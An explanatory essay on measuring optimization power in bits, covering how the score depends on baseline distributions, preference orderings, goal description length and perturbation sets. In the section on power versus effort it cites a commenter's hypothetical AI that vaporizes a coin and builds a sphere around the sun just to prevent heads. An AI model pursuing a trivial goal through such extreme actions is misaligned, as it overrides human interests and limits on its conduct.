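# How measures of optimization power depend on the baseline, the preference ordering and the perturbations chosen

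## What is optimization power, and how is it measured in bits?

Optimization power is a measure of how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. A person planning a journey, a chess program, a search algorithm and natural selection all produce results that would hardly ever come about by chance, and the best-known way to measure their strength is to calculate how rare such results would be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this measure in *Optimization* (2008), using a Toyota Corolla as an example. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms would give a vehicle of any kind, and fewer still would give one as good as the Corolla. The Corolla is not optimal, since better cars are possible, but its designers still hit a very small target, and optimization power measures how small. Yudkowsky restated the idea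 six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and many of the standard objections already appear in the comments under the two posts.

### Outcomes, baseline and ordering

Applying the measure first requires choosing an outcome space, the set of end states that the measure distinguishes. For a game of chess, this could be win, draw and loss, or every possible final position.

The measure also requires a baseline distribution p, which gives the probabilities of those outcomes if the optimization being measured were not taking place. Yudkowsky's first version counts states, which is equivalent to a baseline where all states are equally likely. The same formula works with any other probabilities.

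The third ingredient is a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. It does not show how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function adds that information by assigning numbers to outcomes, so that the differences between them can be compared. Adding a constant to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the preferences the function represents, much as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature. Yudkowsky's measure needs only the ordering, though other authors have tried to build measures on utility.

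### The tail measure

Suppose a process brings about outcome x. The measure takes the baseline probability of getting x or anything that ranks at least as high, and converts this probability into bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome drawn from p ranks at least as high as x)

Each halving of the baseline probability adds one bit, so a result with a probability of 1/2 counts for 1 bit, 1/4 for 2 bits, 1/1024 for 10 bits, and one in a million for about 20 bits. The name "tail measure" suits the formula because it adds up the probability of the whole upper end of the ranking.

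MacDermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives a small example with eight possible outcomes. If all eight are equally likely and the process achieves the second best, two outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. The tail probability is 2/8, and the score is 2 bits. The full set of scores looks like this:

| Outcome achieved | Baseline probability of doing at least as well | Bits |
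|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| Second | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| Third | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4/8 | 1.00 |
| Fifth | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0.00 |

Half of the outcomes score 1 bit or more, and the gap in score between neighbouring outcomes grows towards the top of the ranking. The maximum score depends on the outcome space and the baseline. With eight equally likely outcomes and no ties, it is 3 bits.

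### Surprise on the assumption of no optimizer

Yudkowsky also gives the number a Bayesian reading. It measures how much a result this good would surprise an observer who believed no optimizer was present. A high score would then be strong evidence that an optimizer exists.

The bits stand for how surprising the outcome would be without the optimizer, so a machine can have optimization power even if its engineer understands it completely and is never surprised by it. This point came up in the discussion under MacDermott. Some readers have found the link to surprise odd because it would seem to leave such a machine with no optimization power. In an example from that discussion, a builder gives a room a probability of only 1/2048 of being tidy without a robot. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. The score is the same even if the builder knew all along that the robot would succeed,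 because p describes the room without the robot. If the builder became surer that the room would otherwise stay untidy, and lowered the probability to 1/4096, the score would rise to 12 bits.

Statisticians use the same formula. A P-value is the probability, under some hypothesis and its background assumptions, of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed, and minus its base-2 logarithm is the S-value. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, explain that a result with an S-value of s bits is as surprising as s heads in a row from a fair coin. The conventional threshold of 0.05 is 4.32 bits, slightly more surprising than four heads in a row. Similarly, a process that scores 10 bits of optimization power has done something as unlikely under the baseline as ten heads in a row, which is rare but does happen. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical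 Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, warns that a small tail probability never logically contradicts a model, because the model allows every such result. Deciding whether to give up the model also draws on outside knowledge. In the same way, a high optimization score doesn't logically rule out the assumption that no optimizer was at work, and deciding whether to reject that assumption also draws on outside knowledge.

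### Why bits add

If two systems are independent under the baseline, their scores in bits add, because probabilities of independent events multiply and logarithms turn products into sums. For example, if the chance of doing at least this well is 1/4 in the first system and 1/8 in the second, the chance of doing at least this well in both is 1/32. The scores are 2 bits for the first system, 3 bits for the second and 5 bits for both together.

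This holds only if "at least as good" means at least as good in each system separately. Suppose a process achieves a 7 in each of two copies of the eight-outcome system, with outcomes numbered from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Four of the 64 pairs are at least as good in both systems, so the joint score is 4 bits, the sum of 2 bits for each system. If an observer instead ranks pairs by their total, (8, 6) and (6, 8) count as equal to (7, 7), so six pairs qualify and the joint score drops to 3.4 bits.

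A similar problem arises in statistics. *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values and Their Relation to Other Information Measures* (Greenland and Rafi, 2020) withdraws an earlier statement that S-values from independent studies simply add. The sum is a good summary statistic, but the strength of the combined evidence depends on how improbable a sum that large would be by chance. Two independent results of 10 bits each sum to 20, but the probability of getting a sum of 20 or more by chance is about 15 times 1 in 2²⁰, so the combined evidence is about 16 bits.

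Additivity also means that a machine's score grows when it repeats a task. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states, only one of which is the solution, scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle again and the two rounds are treated as one system with 64 joint states, it scores 6 bits, even though it has not become any stronger. This bothered one commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, who suggested calling the running total the "pressure" that an optimizer has exerted and keeping the word "power" for the score expected from a single run.

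### Uncertain results and the zero point

An expected score is also what one needs when an optimizer does not always get the same result. Let q(x) be the probability of outcome x with the optimizer at work. Its optimization power is then the average of the scores, weighted by q:

OP(q) = Σ q(x) · OP(x)

A solver that reaches the best of eight states 60% of the time, and the second best otherwise, averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 bits. The average can hide large differences in reliability. A gambler who gets a one-in-a-million result half the time and the worst possible result the other half averages about 10 bits, the same as someone who gets a one-in-a-thousand result every time.

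A process that does nothing still scores about 1.44 bits on this average if outcomes vary continuously, with no ties. Its outcomes are random draws from the baseline, so the tail probability of each one, U, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, a draw lands in the top tenth of the ranking one time in ten and in the top hundredth one time in a hundred. The average of −ln U over that interval is exactly 1, so the process scores an average of 1 nat (the unit based on the natural logarithm), which equals 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits.

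Greenland and Rafi state the same fact for S-values and describe the 1 nat as expected noise. Each independent part of a problem contributes its own nat, so if an observer scores a hundred such parts separately and adds the scores, a process that does nothing will total 144 bits on average. The statistician I. J. Good dealt with this by subtracting 1 nat from each score. Greenland and Rafi decided against the correction because it makes every score below 1 nat negative.

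One also can't subtract the same 1.44 bits from every score, because the average score from chance depends on how finely the outcome space divides the world. That average is 1.09 bits for the outcomes in the table above, 0.5 bits for two equally likely outcomes when one is better than the other, and 0 when all outcomes tie. This matters little for a large score, but a score of 1 or 2 bits may be due to luck alone.

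A process that always produces the worst outcome scores zero, the minimum on this scale. It scores lower than blind chance, even though it may be steering very effectively in the wrong direction. A commenter on *Optimization* suggested a different quantity, the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a process with results distributed as q and a baseline p, it is the sum of q(x) · log₂(q(x)/p(x)), and swapping q and p generally changes its value. The KL divergence is zero when a process's results follow the baseline, but it doesn't take the preference ordering into account. If the baseline makes eight outcomes equally likely, a process that always reaches the best one and a process that always reaches the worst both score 3 bits.

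### Ten bits as evidence against an optimizer

Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a gap in the Bayesian reading. To find out whether an optimizer is present, one should use the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the actual result with an optimizer to its probability without one. The tail measure includes only the probability without an optimizer, and it adds in the probability of all the better results that did not happen.

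The commenter's example assumes that any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits. The observed result scores only 10 bits, so it is evidence that no optimizer was present. It could be mistaken for strong evidence of optimization because a result at least that good has a probability of only 1/1024 under the baseline.

The effect still holds under a less strict assumption. With a continuous baseline, the probability of a score between 10 and 11 bits is 1/1024 − 1/2048, or 1/2048. Suppose the optimizer scores below 100 bits one time in a million, and each of the hundred one-bit intervals below 100 is then equally likely. Its probability of scoring between 10 and 11 bits is one in a hundred million, so a score in that range favours "no optimizer" by about 49,000 to 1.

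If we instead know nothing about the optimizer's strength, and treat every one-bit step from 0 to 100 as equally likely, the optimizer has a 1/100 chance of scoring between 10 and 11 bits. The result then favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1, rather than 1024 to 1. Greenland and Rafi cite a general bound that applies when the tail probability P is below about 0.37 and the rival hypotheses belong to a restricted class. Under this bound, the odds against the tested hypothesis can grow by at most a factor of 1/(−e · P · ln P), which is about 54 at 10 bits, also well below 1024.

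The objection is correct, and it limits what can be concluded from a score. Rafi and Greenland make the same point about S-values, where the bits measure evidence against the hypothesis being tested and do not, on their own, support any particular rival. A score of 10 bits means that the baseline would rarely produce such a result. To conclude that an optimizer produced it, an observer also needs some idea of what that optimizer would have done.

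### Power, effort and intelligence

The formula contains no term for the work that went into a result. A commenter named Toby illustrated this with two tasks that each require producing a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. This is much harder than the first task, which takes only a few lines of code, but success scores less because far more strings qualify. Either string that solves the first task also has a tiny description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify something in a chosen language, but this does not lower its score.

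Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once and don't notice the work of inventing it. A searcher that could only try strings at random and learn whether each one passes would find the first task harder. In his view, impressiveness is a more complicated notion that also depends on how humans search, and it should be defined in terms of the simpler notion of optimization power. His other example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers made one large effort and could then win any number of games by pressing a button, while the program had to optimize each game anew.

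Shane Legg, who was then working on definitions of machine intelligence, argued in a comment on *Optimization* that a tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if there is no slope to follow. A simple algorithm on modest hardware could thus get a huge score without being anything like the powerful mind that the measure was supposed to quantify. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used. Intelligence in this sense is efficient optimization, so one would measure it by dividing the optimization power by the resources spent.

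The separation answers part of the objection, but it gives up Yudkowsky's original aim of quantifying the power of a mind. After the reply, the number measures an effect on the world. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains more optimization power than Einstein. Another described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. This AI scores 1 bit, even though it vaporizes the coin and then builds a sphere around the sun to power endless checks that the coin is gone.

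The time and computing a search needs raise a similar difficulty. Tim Tyler, another commenter, noted that if both are unlimited, the best optimizer is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. The reply in the discussion under Armstrong (2012), *How to measure optimisation power*, was that these resources count indirectly, because a machine that runs out of time before it finds anything gets no credit. That works if the score belongs to a whole physical system, including its hardware, power supply and deadline. It does not give the algorithm its own score, because the same search would score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* reopened the topic, Richard Kennaway asked whether power should be a rate, in bits per second. He immediately objected that the rate rises with clock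 speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster does not make it intelligent.

Another example from the discussion under Armstrong shows why scores from different tasks do not compare well. One machine subtracts numbers. Another finds the truth values that make a given logical formula true, a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If the numbers and formulas are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both tasks, the two machines get the same score, although the second could solve a vast range of hard problems and the first can only subtract. When the outcome space, baseline and ordering are fixed, a result with a higher score is at least as good as any with a lower one, but across tasks a higher score means only that the result was rarer under its own task's baseline.

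### Robustness as a second kind of measure

In the same exchange with Legg, Yudkowsky also described an optimizer as something that squeezes the future into a small region from many different starting conditions. This leads to a second family of measures, which includes Alex Flint's account of optimizing systems. These measure how reliably a system still reaches its target after something disturbs it. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, but not after someone cuts the power. A system's target set is the set of outcomes it tends to move towards, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which it reaches them. The disturbances that an observer chooses to test form the perturbation set, and a thermostat looks robust or fragile depending on whether that set includes a power cut. An observer who compares optimizers may therefore have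 to choose a baseline and an ordering for the tail measure, and a perturbation set for a measure of robustness.

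## How much does the result change with the baseline distribution?

The same tidy room can score close to zero or above 60 bits, depending on the baseline distribution. Yudkowsky left the choice of baseline largely open in *Measuring Optimization Power*, describing it only as a prior measure of how likely outcomes are without optimization. Armstrong raised the problem in *How to measure optimisation power* by asking what "a million random tries" at a solution would consist of.

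### Five kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline gives each state the same probability. It requires a list of states but no knowledge of how the world works.

A random-policy baseline replaces the system's choices with random ones and leaves its surroundings unchanged. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and the visitor can predict the arrival but none of the turns. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, suggests that the baseline might be a driver who turns at random at each intersection. If there are ten intersections with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the airport in time, the random driver has a 1 in 59,049 chance of success and the friend scores 15.8 bits.

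The baseline can also be the world with the system removed. MacDermott's default distribution, which describes what we expect to happen if we do not act, is an example. This kind of baseline suits cases where things get better or worse on their own. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (Altair, 2023) calls a tool meant for such cases "counterfactual optimization". For example, if an infection clears up by itself in nine patients out of ten, a doctor whose patient recovers scores 0.15 bits. Counting "recovered" and "still ill" as equally likely would give the doctor 1 bit.

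An observer could also use their own forecast, which includes everything they know about the situation, the optimizer among it.

Finally, people often compare a result with what a competent person would do, and Yudkowsky noticed that they do this without meaning to. Humans give a high probability from the start to a solution they find obvious, so they give little credit for reaching it, even though a chimpanzee might find it very hard to reach. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason why many people in 2008 believed that AI had made no progress. If 95% of adults would do at least as well as a program, the program scores 0.07 bits under this baseline. It could score 40 bits against a random search that needs a trillion tries to do as well.

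### One robot, six scores

The room-tidying robot scores 11 bits because its builder gives the room a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot. Suppose instead that every arrangement of the room is equally likely, and that the room contains 20 objects. Each object can be in any of 50 places, 5 of which count as tidy for that object, and objects can share a place. One arrangement in 10²⁰ is then tidy, so the robot scores 66.4 bits.

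The table adds four more baselines, with made-up but reasonable probabilities. In the random-policy case, the robot drops each object at random into one of five boxes, only one of which is right for that object.

| Baseline | Probability of a tidy room | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's forecast, with the robot in the room | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A competent person who has agreed to tidy up | 0.9 | 0.15 |
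| "Tidy" and "untidy" equally likely | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| The room without the robot | 1/2048 | 11.0 |
| The robot choosing boxes at random | 1 in 95 trillion | 46.4 |
| All arrangements of objects equally likely | 1 in 10²⁰ | 66.4 |

Each score compares the robot with a different baseline. The 66 bits only show that the robot does better than a random shuffle of the room's contents, so someone who would otherwise tidy the room themselves learns little from them.

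The counting score also depends on the number of objects. With 30 instead of 20, it rises to 99.7 bits, even if the builder still thinks the room has a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot.

A random policy has a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as one action. Suppose a typist must produce a particular ten-letter word. Success scores 47 bits against random presses of 26 keys, but 15.6 bits against random choices from a dictionary of 50,000 words. A commenter under *Meaning & Agency* made a related point about a child who struggles to pick something up. An adult would probably do even worse if they had to choose every joint angle or the timing of each nerve signal.

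If the baseline is the builder's full forecast, the score is close to zero because the builder expects the robot to succeed. A forecast is useful as a baseline only if it leaves out the optimizer, which is surprisingly difficult.

### Describing the same outcomes differently

When outcomes vary continuously, calling them all equally likely does not specify a baseline. Suppose a machine can make cubes of any size up to some maximum, larger cubes rank higher, and it makes one with a side 0.9 times the maximum. The score depends on which measure of size is uniformly distributed, even though the possible cubes and their ordering stay the same. If side length is uniform, the chance of a cube at least this large is 0.1, which gives 3.32 bits. If surface area is uniform, the chance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which gives 2.40 bits. If volume is uniform, the chance is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which gives 1.88 bits.

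The scores under uniform side length and uniform volume can differ by at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because no range of sizes is more than three times as probable under uniform volume as under uniform side length. Other descriptions can make the score arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the k-th power of the shortfall from the maximum side is uniform. The cube's shortfall is 0.1, so the chance of doing at least as well is 0.1ᵏ, and the score is 3.32 × k bits. The cube scores 33.2 bits with k = 10 and 0.33 bits with k = 0.1.

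Describing a cube by the tenth power of its shortfall is unnatural, but the formula allows it. Rejecting this description therefore requires a reason from outside the formula, such as a principle of symmetry.

### Lists that are too long or too short

A counting baseline also changes when the list includes outcomes that could never happen. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list where the first entry is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the rest are ways they might break. If the first entry ranks highest and there are 1,023 others, anyone can score 10 bits by doing nothing.

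Impossible outcomes at the top of the ranking have the opposite effect. A process that achieves the best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits. If we add eight impossible outcomes that would have been better, 9 of the 16 are at least as good as the one achieved, and the score drops to 0.83 bits. The commenter concluded that a measure should take into account what would have happened anyway. Impossible outcomes have probability zero under such a baseline, so listing them doesn't change the score.

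It is often unclear where the list should stop. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* used the example of compressing the human genome into the shortest possible program. Searching among programs of up to 10 gigabytes is probably no harder than searching among programs of up to 1 gigabyte, since the good solutions are much shorter than either limit. But if optimization power is measured by counting programs, raising the limit from 1 gigabyte (8 billion bits) to 10 adds 72 billion bits of optimization power for finding the same program, because there are about 2ᴺ programs of fewer than N bits.

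A list of outcomes can also be too short to reflect what an optimizer does. The AI that vaporizes a coin to keep it from landing heads gets only 1 bit because no process can score more than −log₂ of the baseline probability of the best outcome, which is 1/2 for a fair coin. If the baseline coin landed heads 1,023 times out of 1,024, the cap would be 10 bits, however much effort the AI made.

Suppose a simple precaution prevents heads in 99% of tosses, and a huge one does so in 99.9999%. Their average scores are 0.99 and 0.999999 bits, so making failure ten thousand times rarer adds less than 0.01 bits. An observer could allow higher scores by changing the outcome space. For example, requiring that none of 20 separate tosses land heads allows up to 20 bits, but that is a different goal from the one the AI had.

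### Rankings that no baseline can reverse

Changing the baseline can't reverse a comparison between two optimizers that each produce one outcome for certain, as long as they share an outcome space, an ordering and a baseline. Suppose one produces x, the other produces y, and x ranks above y. Every outcome at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, so the outcomes that count towards x's tail probability are a subset of those that count towards y's. The tail probability of x therefore can't be larger than that of y, so x scores at least as many bits as y under any baseline.

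The baseline controls the size of the gap. If it gives zero probability to every outcome that ranks below x but not below y, including y, the two scores are equal. If it makes x and everything better than x extremely rare compared with y, the gap can be arbitrarily large.

This guarantee requires the same baseline for both optimizers, but removing each system from its surroundings generally gives two different baselines. A critic commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Suppose two people both prefer tacos to rice. One gets a taco in Berkeley, where the chance of getting a meal at least this good without trying is 1/2, and scores 1 bit. The other gets rice in the desert, where that chance is 1/1024, and scores 10 bits for the worse meal.

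Removal also gives odd results when two systems can each do the same job. If either of two robots could tidy the room alone, removing one leaves the other to do the work. Each robot then scores about 0.01 bits, although removing both would give the pair 11 bits.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

When results are uncertain, changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two optimizers, even if both are measured against the same baseline. Suppose outcome a is the worst, b is in the middle and c is the best. A cautious optimizer always produces b, while a risky one produces a or c with equal probability.

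| Baseline probabilities of a, b, c | Score of b | Score of c | Cautious optimizer | Risky optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 | 1.58 | **0.58** | **0.79** |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.32 | 4.32 | **3.32** | **2.16** |

Outcome a always scores 0, so the risky optimizer's average is half the score of c. The risky optimizer scores higher under the uniform baseline and lower when a is very likely by default. If b and c are equally likely, the ranking reverses where each has a probability of 1/4.

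Moving from a to b adds 0.58 bits to the score under the uniform baseline and 3.32 bits under the last baseline, while moving from b to c adds 1 bit under both. An optimizer's average score is the sum of these increments, each multiplied by the probability that the optimizer gets at least that far. The cautious optimizer always gets the first increment and never the second, while the risky one gets both half the time. A larger first increment therefore favours the cautious optimizer.

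With finitely many outcomes, an observer can give the steps any heights they like by choosing suitable baseline probabilities. One optimizer therefore scores at least as high as another under every baseline only if, for each level of the ranking, it is at least as likely to reach that level or better. If each optimizer is more likely than the other to reach some level or better, some baselines favour the first and others favour the second. The preference ordering doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking, so the baseline determines which of the two scores higher on the tail measure.

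### A limit on the disagreement

Two observers do not need identical baselines to get similar scores. Suppose their distributions p and p′ agree within a factor c on every set of outcomes, meaning that neither gives any set more than c times the probability that the other does. For an outcome x, let T be the set of outcomes at least as good as x. Then

p′(T)/c ≤ p(T) ≤ c · p′(T)

Taking −log₂ of each part shows that the two scores for x differ by at most log₂ c. The average scores also differ by at most log₂ c, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them.

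If two builders disagree by a factor of 4 about the chance of a tidy room, their scores for the robot differ by 2 bits. A thousandfold disagreement makes a difference of about 10 bits, which matters for the robot but hardly at all for a result that scores 500 bits.

In the three-outcome example, the uniform baseline and the baseline that assigns 0.9 to outcome a give each outcome probabilities that differ by at most a factor of c = 6.67, so a score can change by at most log₂ c = 2.74 bits. The cautious optimizer's score changes by that full amount, from 0.58 to 3.32 bits. Since one optimizer's score can rise while another's falls, a lead is certain to survive a change of baseline only if it is greater than 2 × log₂ c.

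For problems with many parts, c can be enormous because modest disagreements about each part accumulate. Toby's string of ten million identical bits scores 9,999,999 bits if each bit is an independent fair coin toss. If each bit in the baseline instead copies the one before it 90% of the time, each match is worth only 0.152 bits and the total falls to about 1.5 million. If one observer considers an outcome impossible and another considers it only unlikely, no finite c exists and the limit doesn't apply.

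### Finding the agent in order to forget it

Demski objects to how the baseline has to be built. The visitor on the way to the airport expects to arrive in good time whichever turns the friend makes, even random ones, because they trust the friend to be heading there. To use random driving as the baseline, the visitor has to forget the friend's competence but keep everything else they know about cars, roads and the city. Demski suspects that any algorithm for doing this would first need some kind of "agency detector" to identify the friend. The measure could then be used to check an agent someone has already found, but not to find agents by itself.

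The circle alone doesn't determine the baseline either, because we also have to choose what replaces the friend. If nobody does, the car stays at the kerb and the score for arriving has almost no upper limit. If the replacement is a driver who turns at random, the score is 15.8 bits. If it is a typical resident with a 95% chance of getting there in time, the score is 0.07 bits.

A commenter under *Meaning & Agency* thought the problem less serious. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses realizes that some optimization process has been at work. The climber doesn't need to forget anything, because they weren't expecting builders. The commenter also suggested that we can judge how capable a friend is by imagining a typical person in the same situation. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical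 version of it, especially one that does not already rely on some way of detecting agents.

The importance of the objection depends on what the measure is for. It matters little for the robot, whose builder can remove it from the room without any theory of agency. It is much more serious for someone who hopes to discover unknown optimizers inside a large system, because nobody has identified which part to remove.

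The commenter also proposed comparing how far the system's actual path moves up the ordering with the average over all the paths the whole system could follow, so that nothing has to be removed. The average includes the optimizer's own path, but the others outweigh it. This method needs no agency detector, but it still requires a weight for every path, and choosing those weights raises the same problem as choosing between side and volume for the cubes. The commenter accepted this, and thought that optimization only has meaning relative to some expectation. Someone in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already argued that attempts to avoid a counterfactual baseline tend to end up with an equivalent one that merely looks objective.

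Demski's own proposal uses the honest beliefs of the observer, Alice, so she needn't imagine a world without the agent, Bob. Alice sees Bob as an agent with a certain goal if, on learning his choice, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. Demski calls this relation endorsement. The basic definition gives only a yes or a no, so Demski suggests comparing agents by whether Alice would still follow one of them after hearing from the other.

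A commenter showed that these comparisons are not transitive, so they do not always rank agents consistently. Suppose Alice is guessing a hidden coin toss. Zoe is wrong one time in a hundred, Yusuf is wrong one time in four, and Xenia only reveals whether Zoe is wrong. Alice follows Zoe over Yusuf and Yusuf over Xenia, but she stops following Zoe when Xenia reveals that Zoe is wrong.

Another reader asked whether Alice could recognize a chess player weaker than herself, since she would not copy that player's moves. The commenter who had defended the baseline raised a similar problem about children, who are clearly agents even though adults do everything better. Demski replied that children often surprise adults while pursuing their own goals. Where children still don't fit the definition, an observer can judge them from a "smaller" perspective, using the beliefs that someone with less time,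 memory or data might hold. The same method might work for weak chess players. The observer no longer has to invent a world without the agent, but still has to choose how small a perspective to use, and whether the agent looks capable depends on that choice.

### Whose probabilities?

Another objection is that the baseline depends on the observer. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, critics argued that optimization should be a fact about the world, as length is, while probabilities are part of an observer's model of the world. Only one course of events actually happens, so the more an observer knows, the fewer alternatives seem possible, until nothing counts as an optimizer. One critic saw the same problem in thermodynamics. If entropy measures our uncertainty, we seem forced to conclude that ice cubes melt because we become less sure of their state. Another participant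 hoped to avoid relying on the observer's uncertainty by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the state.

MacDermott replied that the baseline is a fixed alternative, so learning more about the actual world can raise the score as well as lower it. MacDermott also offered a controlled experiment for anyone who distrusts imagined alternatives. The experimenter sets up the messy room with the robot in it and records the result, then sets up the room the same way without the robot and records what happens.

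This is a good answer for the robot. Two observers who disagree about the room can settle the matter by running the experiment, because the baseline probability is now a frequency they can measure. A simple rule about what to leave out of the room also replaces the agency detector.

But rare outcomes are hard to measure this way. If the room ends up tidy once in 2,048 runs without the robot, there is a 37% chance of seeing no tidy rooms in 2,048 such runs. An experimenter who sees none can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 3/2048, which means a score of at least 9.4 bits. Confirming the 66-bit score obtained by counting arrangements would take more than 10²⁰ runs. Scores that high come from a model, such as one that assumes each object lands in its place independently of the others. The experiment can test such a model only where tidy rooms are common enough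 to observe.

The meaning of "in the same way" is also unclear. If the experimenter could restore every atom, and the physics were deterministic, the room without the robot would end up the same each time. The baseline probability of a tidy room would then be either 0, which gives the robot an infinite score, or 1, which gives it a score of zero. Any probability in between comes from what the experimenter allows to vary.

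Suppose the owner expects guests on one day in 1,024, tidies up on half of those days, and never tidies otherwise. Over all days, the chance of a tidy room without the robot is 1/2048, so the robot scores 11 bits. If the experimenter runs the test only on days when guests are expected, the robot scores 1 bit. If the experimenter uses only the other days, the score is infinite, because the room would never be tidy without the robot.

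Once someone has specified the setup, the score is as objective as a drug's effect measured against a control group, but the observer still chooses the setup. The critic with the taco example considered this the whole difficulty, because an observer who can say how likely a taco is in Berkeley and in the desert has already mostly worked out how hard it is to get one. Yudkowsky's largest examples have no control group. Nobody can rerun Earth's history without natural selection, or remove Toyota's engineers and see whether a Corolla still appears, so the baseline has to come from a model that someone chose.

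## Where does the preference ordering come from when nobody states it?

An observer cannot ask a bacterium or an unfamiliar computer program what it prefers, so the observer has to infer the ordering from what the system does. If the observer chooses the ordering after seeing the result, the measure becomes trivial, because every outcome is the best one under some ordering and then gets the highest score its baseline probability allows. For example, a broken robot that scatters socks would get that score under an ordering that ranks the resulting arrangement of socks first.

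### Thirty coin tosses

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky raises the problem by asking how we know that no mind wanted the exact random-looking sequence produced by 30 coin tosses. There are 2³⁰ possible sequences, about a billion, so that sequence scores 30 bits under an ordering that puts it first. Thirty heads in a row also score 30 bits under the ordering "the more heads, the better".

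The difference lies in how long it takes to state the goal. There is hardly any shorter way to specify a random-looking sequence than to list the tosses, which takes about 30 bits. "As many heads as possible" might take 5 bits in a language with short names for 32 simple goals. If we subtract the description length of the goal from the score, the random-looking sequence scores about zero and the run of heads scores about 25 bits.

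Yudkowsky bases this charge on the principle of minimum message length, which favours the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete message about the data. Here the message specifies what a mind wants and how powerful it is, then the remaining details of the result. Ascribing a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the whole message. When all sequences are equally likely, each bit of optimization power saves one bit of detail, because it halves the number of possible sequences remaining. Stating the power as a whole number from 0 to 30 takes about 5 bits.

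| Result of 30 tosses | Goal | Power | Remaining detail | Total | Saving on 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 27 heads and 3 tails | 5 | 5 | 12.1 | 22.1 | 7.9 |
| Random-looking, with its own ordering | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 | −5 |

The middle row needs 12.1 bits of detail because 4,526 sequences have at least 27 heads.

Subtracting the length of a goal's description from its score offsets the freedom to choose an ordering afterwards. Suppose no description in the language is the beginning of another. If each goal with an L-bit description gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the weights add up to at most 1. Under the baseline, the chance that such a goal scores at least L + s bits is at most 2⁻ᴸ × 2⁻ˢ, so the chance that any goal does so is at most 2⁻ˢ. However many orderings an observer tries, they have at most a 1/1024 chance of finding one that still scores at least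 10 bits after the subtraction. A goal fixed in advance needs no subtraction, so a conjuror who seals a sequence in an envelope and then tosses that sequence scores the full 30 bits.

This test keeps an observer from mistaking noise for purpose, but a two-headed coin passes it easily because it gives 30 heads every time. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that no description without goals works better. "The coin always comes up heads" is as short as "the coin always wants to come up heads" and predicts just as much, so the goal is unnecessary. Goals are useful when an observer can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take.

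The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered the thermostat a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case, because a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Laurent Orseau and colleagues used this kind of comparison to calculate the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". Their method gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent picks the best action apart from occasional random ones, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) explains.

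The second condition makes the answer depend on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind powerful enough to model human brains as machinery might not need to ascribe goals to people.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy applies the same idea to policies. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does after every possible history of actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, score a policy π by how rarely a random policy would match it. In simplified notation:

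g(π) = −log₂ P(a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as π)

This is the tail measure with policies as outcomes and ξ as the baseline. One suggested choice for ξ is a simplicity prior, which gives a policy a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ if its shortest program has K bits. A policy then scores highly when no short program performs as well.

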